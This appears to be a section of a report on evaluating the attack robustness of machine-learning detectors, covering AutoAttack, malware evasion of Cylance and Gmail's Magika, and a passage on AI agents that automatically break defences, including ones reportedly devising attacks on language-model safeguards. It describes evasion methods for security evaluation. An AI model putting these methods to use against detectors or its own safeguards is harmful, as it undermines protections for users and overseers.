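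Some attacks stopped too early. Another randomised defence had been tested only with a single-step attack, and a search with many steps brought its accuracy to zero. Programming errors can also make attacks fail. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes attacks that return the last version they tried, even when an earlier version had already fooled the classifier. A standard attack in each of the four most widely used libraries had this flaw. An attack suite built on any of these libraries would have repeated the error with every product it tested.

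### AutoAttack and the case for a standard test

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could end up with a poor test, and blamed the lack of a procedure that works without being tuned to each defence. They therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which leaves the tester almost nothing to adjust. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and halve their step size when progress stalls. A third uses the gradient to look for a small change that moves the input across the boundary between two labels. The fourth uses no gradients, only the classifier's outputs from up to 5,000 queries. One of the attacks has an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, so a defence can't block it by multiplying them by ten.

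AutoAttack is a suite of target-optimised attacks. Its methods are fixed, but each search responds to the classifier under test. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the inventors had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%. These results strongly support the weaker claim about attack suites, that they find flaws, because nobody had to study each defence to get them.

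*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best available estimate of its accuracy, which takes other attacks into account. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack its current standard tool. Security benchmarks could also report both figures, so that a product's score could reflect successful attacks found after the test.

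Some checks can reveal a faulty attack before anybody relies on its result. Besides comparing white-box and black-box attacks, as described earlier, Athalye and colleagues look for single-step attacks that beat many-step ones, and for random changes that succeed where a guided search found nothing. Either result means the search is getting stuck. *Indicators of Attack Failure* turns some of these checks into automatic warnings, including one for when a search finds a successful version and then discards it. Such warnings would suit a standard suite well because they can run on every product and distinguish a product that resisted the attack from an attack that didn't work properly.

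AutoAttack also needs checking. When it finds no change that fools the model, it returns the original picture. This does no harm in a direct test, but in a transfer test, where the tester tries the same pictures on a second model, that model gets credit for resisting pictures that were never altered.

Tramèr and colleagues accept standard attacks only as a "useful sanity check". AutoAttack's published results covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it had only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defences completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject altered pictures. Tramèr's team wants researchers to concentrate on attacks designed for the defence and move the standard ones to an appendix. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Both teams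 therefore agree that passing a standard test isn't enough, although failing one is informative. They disagree about where researchers should put their effort, which matters to buyers because only standard attacks produce figures they can compare across products.

Every suite also has to stop its attacks at some point, which Athalye and colleagues regard as a weakness. They argue that a test shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is reasonable for a white-box attacker working on their own computer, but less convincing when the detector runs as a cloud service. The service can count an attacker's queries and cut them off, so needing ten times as many may be a real obstacle.

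Malware testers can't use AutoAttack unchanged. Three of its four attacks need a gradient, and the tree model that ranked first in EXE-Bench doesn't have a usable one. All four also change pixel values freely, and changing bytes that freely would break most programs. Testers can still copy AutoAttack's approach of choosing a fixed set of different attacks, leaving no settings to tune, and running every attack on every detector.

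### No attack is best everywhere

Choosing the attack methods is hard. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split well-known white-box attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested these on seven datasets: one of phishing websites, one of malware activity in computer memory, two of network intrusions and three of images.

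To rank the attacks, they imagined an ideal attacker who always uses whichever of the 576 works best at each budget. An attack's shortfall is the area between its own curve and the ideal one,

G(a) = ∫ [acc(a, b) − minₐ′ acc(a′, b)] db,

where acc(a, b) is the model's accuracy under attack a at budget b, and the minimum is over all 576 attacks. A shortfall of zero would mean that a single attack was best at every budget. None of the attacks achieved this. Some of the new combinations also beat the well-known attacks, so a suite made up of famous attacks isn't necessarily a strong one.

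The ranking of attacks changed with the data, the model and the threat model. When the budget limited the largest change to any one feature, attacks that did well on one intrusion dataset did almost equally well on the other. This is encouraging for a suite that tests one kind of product, since attacks chosen on one set of network data may remain good choices on another. Rankings from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, didn't carry over to any other dataset, which is a problem for security testers who choose attacks for their reputation in image research.

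Adversarial training could completely change which attacks worked best. On handwritten digits, under one threat model, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained version. If a suite's designers keep the ten attacks that do the most damage to ordinary detectors, and vendors respond with adversarial training, the suite may then consist largely of attacks that are no longer among the strongest, and scores will rise by more than the products have improved.

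Sheatsley and colleagues altered lists of features with full knowledge of the model, and didn't require the results to correspond to working programs or valid traffic. The exact rankings may therefore not apply to real files. But with real files, the best choice of attack also depends on the need to keep the file working, so there is little reason to expect one attack to be best in every case.

Some newer tools choose the combination of attacks automatically. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes one that builds an ensemble from AutoAttack's components. Sheatsley and colleagues describe another, Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for the combination of known parts that works best against a new defence. These tools work more like an adaptive attacker, who would also try several tools and keep the one that works, but they still can't produce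 an attack that needs a technique missing from their parts.

### Malware and spam classifiers

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) showed in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that a fully automated search could evade security classifiers. They tested it on PDFrate and Hidost, which detect malicious PDF documents. The search imitated evolution, altering a malicious document at random and looking for a version that still did its damage but that the classifier labelled benign. It found such a version for all 500 malicious documents they started with, against both classifiers.

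If the attack's true success rate were below about 99.4%, a run of 500 successes out of 500 would happen less than 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The classifiers therefore have almost no robustness to the same method on similar documents. Xu and colleagues conclude that the result raises serious doubts about classifiers that rely on superficial features of a file. Such features can change while the malicious behaviour stays the same.

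Qi's research group, QData, also reports a black-box attack on text classifiers that slightly changes the spelling of important words. It reduced accuracy on a collection of spam emails from 99% to about 40%, and the altered messages had a similar effect on other models. Spam is convenient for a standard suite because a person can usually still read a slightly misspelt message, so the suite needs no sandbox to confirm that the message works.

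Both experiments attacked ordinary classifiers, so they aren't directly comparable to the image studies, which attacked defences that somebody had already vouched for. Saha and colleagues' work is a closer match. They found that a proposed defence, MalConv with no negative weights in its last layer, could be easier to evade than the original MalConv. Security research has nothing on the scale of the three image studies, and it is hard to say whether its defences would resist new attacks better or worse than the image defences did. Attackers have to keep a program working, which makes a new attack harder to design, but they don't have to keep their changes small, which is the main restriction in the image studies.

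### Overfitting to a suite

Vendors can train their detectors on the attacks in a published suite, but training on one attack often does little to stop another, as Li and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues found with malware detectors. The image studies show that the strength of the training attack matters too. One of the nine ICLR defences encodes each pixel so as to block the gradient, and its inventors combined this with adversarial training. The model kept 80% accuracy against the attack used in training, but only 30% against Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack. A model with adversarial training and no special encoding kept about 50%. A sign of this weakness was already in the inventors' own results, where a black-box transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack did.

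*Auto-ART* (2026) summarises MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When scored on their worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A model can therefore do well against the attack it was built to resist and still be useless against an attacker who can choose from all nine.

Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. With a fixed sample set, for example, a vendor could store a fingerprint of every file and block exact matches. The product would score 100%, but any of the files would evade it after a single-byte change. Target-optimised attacks are harder to game because their files differ each time, but a filter that removes the one kind of change a suite makes would have much the same effect.

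A vendor can overfit without intending to cheat. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 60% on malicious files under attack, and tests each version on a different sample of 100 files. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/100)), so the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. If the vendor releases that version and advertises its score, it overstates the product's robustness by about nine points. Testing every version on the same 100 files would make the scores rise and fall together, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

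Whoever runs a suite can check for overfitting by keeping some attacks private. If a product catches 90% of files under the published attacks and 50% under private ones of similar strength, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test. The private attacks should differ in kind from the published ones, since the same tuning would mostly work on new files from the same tools. They also become less useful once vendors learn what they are, so somebody has to keep inventing new ones.

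### Can AI agents design the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". Five years later, Tramèr and Carlini helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far AI agents can automate such attacks. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from 46 research papers, along with 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within a set limit. A defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its normal level.

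General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. An agent designed for the task did better when it attacked in four stages. Using the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the form it needed, obtained a gradient for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13, and completed a full attack on 11 (21%). It failed on 29 of the other 40 before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

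The simplified defences were much easier to break, and an agent using an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24. These defences are based on ideas from the research literature but were rewritten to be easy to analyse, so much of the agents' difficulty with the research code came from its untidiness. Untidy code can make a defence look robust to an automated tester, but it doesn't protect against a patient attacker.

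The attempts cost between $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed full attacks on six of the 51 research defences, at roughly $4 for each defence broken, and o1 completed three, at roughly $64 each. Both vendors and criminals could afford to run these attacks after every update.

Agents' scores on the benchmark rose within months. The July 2025 version of the benchmark paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones, and that several agents together broke 37% and 87%. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language-model safeguards that outperformed more than 30 existing attack methods, and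 argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

An agent could make a suite defence-aware, since it reads the defence before choosing an attack. The suite's documentation would standardise the agent's model, instructions, tools, time and budget instead of the attacks, and each product would face whatever attacks the agent devised. Results would be less repeatable, because an agent may find an attack on one run and miss it on the next. The organisers would need to run the test several times per product and retest older products whenever they changed the model.

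A pass would still mean little unless the agent usually finds the flaws that exist. Suppose 90% of products have a serious flaw, and the agent finds it in a share s of them. After the agent fails, the chance that the product is flawed anyway is

0.9(1 − s) / [0.9(1 − s) + 0.1].

At s = 37%, this is 85%, hardly lower than before the test. At s = 90%, it falls to 47%. The 37% score may understate what the agents could find, because some of the 51 defences might be sound, but the calculation still shows how good an agent must be before its failure is reassuring. The organisers should also report how far the agent got, because its failure is evidence of resistance only if it managed to run the product and try a working attack on it.

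Testing security products this way would be harder than testing image defences. The agents had the image defences' source code, which security vendors seldom share, and nobody had to check that an altered image still worked. Agents are also limited by the testers' threat model. If the rules only allow an agent to add content to a file, as in most of EXE-Bench's attacks, it won't exploit the fact that a network reads only the first 100 KB, however well it understands the defence.

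## Attack tests on commercial and deployed detectors

Researchers usually test commercial products from the outside, by buying a copy or sending files to a service and watching what gets through. Two studies from 2004 did this with virus scanners and network intrusion detectors that relied on signatures and other hand-written rules. The results show how much the outcome of a test depends on how the tester chooses the attacks, but not how well machine learning resists attack, because none of these products was a learned classifier.

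### Thousands of variants of eight viruses

*Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) tested three commercial scanners, from Norton, McAfee and Sophos, on eight viruses written in Visual Basic. All three scanners detected every virus in its original form. Christodorescu and Jha then wrote software that disguised each virus without changing what it did, by renaming variables, adding code that had no effect, rearranging instructions or encoding part of the program. The software varied the details at random and produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus. Christodorescu and Jha tested every scanner on the same variants, which makes this an early fixed sample set.

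The table gives the share of variants that each scanner missed, for four of the viruses.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Melissa | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100% | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100% | 38% |

McAfee would have ranked as by far the weakest scanner in a test that used only Anna Kournikova, but first in a test that used only Melissa.

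The signatures explain much of this variation. Christodorescu and Jha also devised an algorithm that used only a scanner's output to find which lines of a virus it matched. Sophos appeared to match the entire text of Melissa, Lucky2 and Yovp, and it missed every variant of each. Norton's signature for Anna Kournikova covered only 3% of the virus, so most variants remained recognisable. However, Norton missed 85% of the Lucky2 variants even though its signature covered only 6% of that virus.

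The number of queries the algorithm needs grows roughly as k log n for a virus of n lines and a signature of k lines, so finding a two-line signature in a 100-line virus takes on the order of a dozen queries. An attacker who knows the signature can then change only those lines. Vendors can't simply respond with shorter or looser signatures, because those cause false alarms. Even the existing signatures caused one when Christodorescu and Jha typed those they had recovered into a draft of their paper, and the antivirus software on one of their computers quarantined the document.

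Rearranging and encoding the code caused far more misses than renaming variables or adding useless code. This was useful to the vendors, especially since fairly simple program analysis can undo the rearranging. But Christodorescu and Jha warn against using the results to compare the three scanners, because the test doesn't cover all their strengths and weaknesses. They didn't measure false alarms, and every virus was in Visual Basic. Their conclusion that the state of the art was "dismal" therefore rests on a narrow sample, although Sophos's failure on every variant of three viruses is hard to excuse.

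### A manual evaluation that reached the opposite conclusion

*Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits* (Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti, 2004) tested Snort, a free intrusion detector, and RealSecure, a leading commercial one. The tests used ten published exploits, which are programs that break into a computer through a known software flaw. Both products detected all ten in their original form.

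Vigna and colleagues' tool generated variants of ten exploits by combining known evasion techniques. These techniques changed how the traffic was divided into packets, changed the format of a request, or disguised the malicious code itself. They ran each variant against a computer with the flaw that the exploit targeted and discarded any variant that failed to break in. They stopped testing an exploit as soon as one working variant got past the detector. At least one working variant got past Snort for six of the ten exploits, and past RealSecure for nine.

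The testing firm NSS had recently evaluated similar versions of both products by hand, using many of the same techniques, and concluded that both were quite resistant to evasion. Vigna and colleagues attribute the different results to automation, since nobody can try every combination of techniques manually.

If one variant in 1,000 gets past a detector, a person who tries 20 variants has a 2% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.999²⁰), while a program that tries 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. The tool could generate about a hundred variants of some exploits and several hundred thousand of others.

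Number is only part of the explanation, because a hand-made suite also tends to contain the published example of each technique. One technique inserts control codes into the commands sent to a file server, and a public evasion tool had been doing this since 2000. Both Snort and RealSecure removed the particular codes that this tool inserted, but they missed other codes of the same kind. Both products would have passed a test with the original tool, and the test report could truthfully have listed the technique as covered. An attack suite for learned detectors can likewise include every known class of attack but test only one example of each, which may be the one that vendors have already fixed.

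The two evaluations may also contradict each other less than they seem to. Vigna and colleagues counted an exploit as evading detection once one variant succeeded, however many had failed before it. A tester who measures the share of attempts detected could call the same product resistant.

Vigna and colleagues don't claim to have covered all possible variants, and they decline to rank the two products because their search wasn't exhaustive. They also didn't measure false alarms or test the detectors amid ordinary traffic. They chose the exploits partly because they were easy to vary, so the headline figures of six in ten and nine in ten are probably too high for exploits in general.

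A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Improving Signature Testing Through Dynamic Data Flow Analysis*, suggests that choosing variants selectively improves such a test more than trying more of them. Kruegel, Balzarotti and colleagues monitored a detector while it processed an attack and recorded which bytes influenced its decision. Their tool then generated only variants that changed those bytes. For one web attack, this reduced the number of candidates from tens of millions to a few hundred or fewer, and for another it left only five. In each experiment, the first variant they tried got past the detector and still broke into the target.

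The evidence is limited, since they report only five evasions, and in four of them they already knew the signature or had written it. The fifth was against a Symantec product whose signature was secret. Still, the experiments show that tens of millions of variants add little to a test if nearly all differ only in parts of the traffic that the detector ignores.

### Cylance and the online game

The best-known attack on a commercial learned detector, in July 2019, targeted CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from a company that BlackBerry had bought that year for $1.4 billion. The product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but its neural network took precedence over them. Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the company had trained the system on about a billion files and that the system examined about four million features.

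Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how two researchers at Skylight Cyber bought a copy of the product and took it apart to learn how it scored files. They found that Cylance had given special treatment to certain families of harmless programs, apparently to prevent false alarms, and that this treatment could outweigh everything else in a file. When they added text from one of those programs, an online game, to malicious files without changing the malicious code, the product classified most of them as harmless.

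The product scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most clearly benign. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. The researchers also ran altered files on a computer with the product switched on, and it didn't recognise their malicious behaviour.

Published success rates differ. Vice reports that about 84% of 384 malicious files got past the product. Skylight's own summary, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, gives a rate close to 90% and says that all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 also got past. Cylance obtained only 50% in its internal tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw. The choice of files may explain much of the gap. CERT concludes that an attacker would need little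 effort at either rate. This is reasonable, because even the lower rate would let an attacker reuse half of their existing malware without rewriting it.

BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Some files failed to get through, which supports the first point. The second is less reassuring, because the researchers tested the malware on a running computer, where the other components could have stopped it.

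A standard attack suite might not have found this weakness before Skylight did. Adding content from harmless programs is now a routine attack, included in both secml-malware and EXE-Bench, but whether it would have exposed the weakness in Cylance depends on which programs supplied the content. Content from office software might have had little effect, whereas content from the right game would have defeated the product almost every time. Skylight's researchers found the game by studying the product, so theirs was a defence-aware attack. Once they had found it, anyone could have added the same text to other files without understanding the detector, and a suite could easily have included the attack.

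Ordinary testing hadn't revealed the weakness either. In a test that Cylance commissioned from SE Labs, a 2015 version of the software detected malware that didn't appear until 2016 and 2018. This is good evidence that the model could recognise new malware, but none of that malware had been designed to exploit the model's preference for certain games, so the test couldn't have exposed it.

BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance deployed the patch on July 21, three days after the disclosure. Skylight's chief executive had predicted a slower and more expensive repair because the special treatment existed to prevent false alarms, and removing it might bring them back. BlackBerry's statement gives no false positive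 rate before or after the change, so it is unclear whether false alarms increased.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" gave attackers enough freedom to try again. It inferred this from attacks on image classifiers, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether file structure restricts attackers more than image structure does. Results on other file-based detectors, such as MalConv, support this inference, but they don't measure how well the patched Cylance model would have resisted a second attack.

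The centre advised developers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox. The advice about toolkits is sensible but probably wouldn't have prevented this case. Eykholt and colleagues note that most attack libraries were designed for images and text. A vendor would have had to adapt the toolkits to programs, and even then they wouldn't have contained the game.

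### Trying laboratory attacks on commercial scanners

Researchers can also test commercial products without reverse-engineering them, by preparing files to evade a laboratory model and then uploading them to VirusTotal. This transfer attack tests dozens of products at once and doesn't require vendors' cooperation. Researchers also don't need to query the products while preparing the files.

Eykholt and colleagues used URET, their general-purpose toolkit, on 93 malicious programs that a model trained on EMBER had classified correctly. They made at most three changes per program and produced 38 altered files for the commercial scanners. The scanners on VirusTotal detected an average of 82% of the original files and 58% of the altered ones. The lowest detection rate for any scanner fell from 50% to 6%, while the highest stayed at about 90%.

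Individual products varied widely around these averages. Eykholt and colleagues list six unnamed scanners separately, and the drop for these ranged from 2 to 44 percentage points. In the overall results, no scanner detects more than 90% of the original files, but three of these six are credited with 100%. Given this inconsistency and the sample of only 38 altered files, the results are best treated as rough.

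It is also unclear why detection fell. Eykholt and colleagues point out that VirusTotal's scanners include both signature-based and other products. One of the changes they allowed was packing, which can prevent a signature from matching. Some scanners may have missed the files because the changes hid a known pattern, rather than because a learned model made the same mistake as the laboratory model. A control test could check this by applying equally large changes chosen at random. If those reduced detection just as much, the laboratory model would have contributed nothing. The files would still have exposed a weakness in the scanners, but one that Christodorescu and Jha had already found in 2004.

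Demetrio and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of transfer with a single file. They added content from harmless programs to a sample of the Petya ransomware, targeting a tree model in their laboratory. The number of products on VirusTotal that detected the file fell from 59 to 40. They chose this case as an illustration, so the drop of 19 isn't an average. However, they report that earlier work had reproduced the effect on many other malicious programs.

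The altered Petya file could still be useful to an attacker, even though 40 of the 59 products caught it, because a victim usually has only one antivirus product. An attacker who knows which one it is needs to get past only that product. Buyers likewise learn little from an average across VirusTotal and need the result for the product they are considering.

Attacks don't transfer reliably to commercial products. Košťál and Jureček tested leading antivirus products against their own large set of altered malware, and most of the products resisted it well. The studies used different files, changes and products, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

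### Gmail's file-type model

The most detailed public test of a deployed system was of Gmail, and Google staff took part. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked a Gmail component that does not itself look for malware.

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment. Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures. If it finds no match, software identifies the file type and sends the file to a suitable scanner, such as one that specialises in malicious PDFs. One of the tools used for this step is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes as open-source software. Magika identifies file types more accurately than the older rule-based tools, and Google reported that it allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. Its developers had warned that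 they hadn't designed it to withstand attacks. Gmail adopted it anyway for its accuracy, and came to depend on it for some file types.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. Nasr and colleagues first tested 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, without requiring the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them. They then changed only parts of a file that don't affect how it works, and tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes, about 0.8% of what Magika reads, misled it in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

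The 90% applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole. As a proof of concept against the complete system, Nasr and colleagues sent an altered malicious PDF from one account to another, and Gmail delivered it. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it. The attack also had to get past Gmail's file-name rules and its other tools for identifying file types. Getting past them could make the attachment less likely to open on some recipients' computers. The test shows that the weakness could let malware through, but it doesn't measure how often.

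The researchers had unusually good access because Magika's published version had exactly the same parameters as the one in Gmail, which they confirmed by sending test files and comparing the results. They could therefore run white-box attacks on their own computers without querying Gmail during the search. Any outsider could have downloaded the model and done the same. Unlike an outsider, however, the researchers had the Gmail team's permission in advance, and several of them had helped to develop Magika. They sent the malware only to accounts they controlled.

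### Why a test of the malware scanners would miss it

A standard suite for malware detectors would normally give altered PDFs to the PDF scanner and count how many it caught, which assumes that the PDFs reach the right scanner. A suite designed for security classifiers would leave out Magika, because it labels files by type rather than as malicious or benign.

The effect on the whole system can be large. Let r be the share of malicious PDFs that go to the wrong scanner, d the share that the PDF scanner catches, and w the share that the wrong scanner catches. The system's detection rate is then

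D = (1 − r)d + rw.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs under attack and the wrong scanner catches 10%. If an attacker can misdirect 90% of the files to the wrong scanner, the system catches only 18.5% of all the malicious PDFs (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10). A suite aimed at the PDF scanner would correctly measure its 95% detection rate but miss the effect of misdirection. Improving that scanner from 95% to 99% would raise the system's detection rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

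OBELISK, the layered malware detector, had a similar weakness, since a file that its tree model misclassified could skip the emulator. In both systems, a component that decides which checks to run matters as much to security as the checks themselves. Sending altered files through the complete service would test such components, but this takes longer, and a failure doesn't show which part of the service caused it. A tester who knows how the service is arranged can test each component and then check whether an error in one gets malware past the rest, as Nasr and colleagues did.

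### The defence that Google deployed

After finding the weakness, Nasr and colleagues looked for a way to keep Magika public while using a different, private model in Gmail. They assumed that an attacker would know how the private model worked and how Google had trained it, but not its parameters or any secret key. Such an attacker could train substitute models and try a transfer attack.

Several simple defences failed against an attacker with enough computing power:

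- Retraining the model from a different random starting point reduced the attack's success from 90% to 35% with ten changed bytes, if the attacker prepared files on a single substitute. When the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, success approached that of a direct attack.
- Keeping secret which parts of a file the model read made transfer much harder at first. With thousands of substitutes, success rose above 90%. An attacker who sent test files to the private model could narrow down the secret and needed fewer substitutes.
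- Adversarial training helped only up to the number of changed bytes used in training. Beyond that, attacks succeeded almost every time. Training against ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%, which is too low for a service on Gmail's scale.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally applies at least ten. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key can't predict how a small change to the file will affect them. More rounds would hide more, but they would also destroy the patterns the model needs, and accuracy fell significantly when Nasr and colleagues added them. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

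In a test of this defence, the attacker had 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. Attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded against the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random can also cause errors.

The impressive drop in attack success, from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes, is partly due to Google no longer publishing the model that Gmail uses. The first attacker had a copy of the model, and the second had neither the model nor the key. Plain retraining is a fairer comparison, because that attacker also lacked the private model. One extra substitute noticeably helped the attacker there, and many almost restored the original success rate, whereas 512 substitutes achieved little against the scrambled model. This is good evidence that the key itself adds protection.

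Nasr and colleagues tested their own defence, a practice that has often led to overconfidence in image research. But they assumed an attacker who knew the method, and their team included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break many of the image defences. They also state that an attacker could still defeat the defence by obtaining the model and its key, or by sending Gmail enough files and using its responses to guide the search. In their tests, direct attacks on the model succeeded more often than transfer attacks.

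## How real attackers differ from test attacks

Researchers with no malicious intent carried out the attacks on Cylance and Gmail, and many other well-known attacks on machine learning have similar origins. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases, most of them from a list kept by the US research organisation MITRE, and finds that they often involved no malicious attacker. These cases show what a capable person could do, but they are a poor guide to how criminals usually behave.

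An attack suite can therefore omit attacks that a capable attacker would use, which makes a product's score too high. It can also include attacks that nobody uses, which can make the score too low and change which product scores highest.

Suppose detector A catches 95% of malicious files when testers alter them in the ways criminals currently use, and 40% when testers apply a laboratory method that no criminal uses. Detector B catches 80% and 75%. If the test suite counts a file as detected only when the detector catches both versions, A scores at most 40% and B at least 55%. B therefore ranks first, although A gives better protection today. This ranking could be a mistake, depending on whether criminals ever adopt the laboratory method. Researchers disagree about whether they will.

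### Limits that real attackers don't have

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defending image classifiers places unrealistic limits on the attacker. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. For instance, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

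Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit. Spammers and malware authors may submit anything that still delivers the advertisement or does the damage. A spammer who designs an image from scratch, for example, has no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because it made more realistic assumptions. But they criticise at least two papers on malware defences that allowed the attacker only a few changes to the detector's list of features, since malware authors have no reason to respect such a limit.

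A limit on the size of changes can exclude large rewrites that a real attacker would be happy to make and fill the suite with searches for tiny changes that an attacker doesn't need. EXE-Bench largely avoids both problems by allowing megabytes of added content, but like most suites it still gives the attacker a fixed collection of malicious programs to disguise.

A real attacker can often choose which program to use as well as how to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues mention a distinction from spam research between getting one particular message through a filter and getting any message through. The second is much easier. If a detector catches 98% of malicious programs, and an attacker has 100 that would serve equally well, the chance that at least one gets through unaltered is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming independent misses.

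*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also argues that the most commonly studied attacks are not a significant concern for deployed systems. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) finds that papers still often describe a "real attack" too vaguely to withstand scrutiny.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case that suites contain attacks that real attackers don't use, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and industry practitioners. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

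They then examined a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Of those imitating the 40 most frequently targeted sites, it referred 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The rest were unlike anything in its training data.

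The 100 phishing pages relied on simple visual tricks. The most common were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages combined several tricks, so the counts for all tricks add up to 147. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer low-effort, effective tricks that are unlikely to come from gradient calculations.

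This is good evidence that a suite for phishing detectors should include blurred and cropped logos. It is weaker evidence that the suite can leave out optimised attacks, because the researchers looked only at pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful optimised attack would make the detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless, and analysts never saw pages classified that way.

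The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks are optimised, and 95% of the optimised attacks and 50% of the simple ones evade detection. Defenders who study only the attacks they caught will see 5 optimised attacks and 450 simple ones, so about 1% of attacks will appear to be optimised. The true share is 10% of all attacks and 17% of those that evade detection.

Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell from a finished page whether its maker used an optimiser or guessed well. They concede that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. The paper repeats the 2022 finding without adding new observations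 of attackers.

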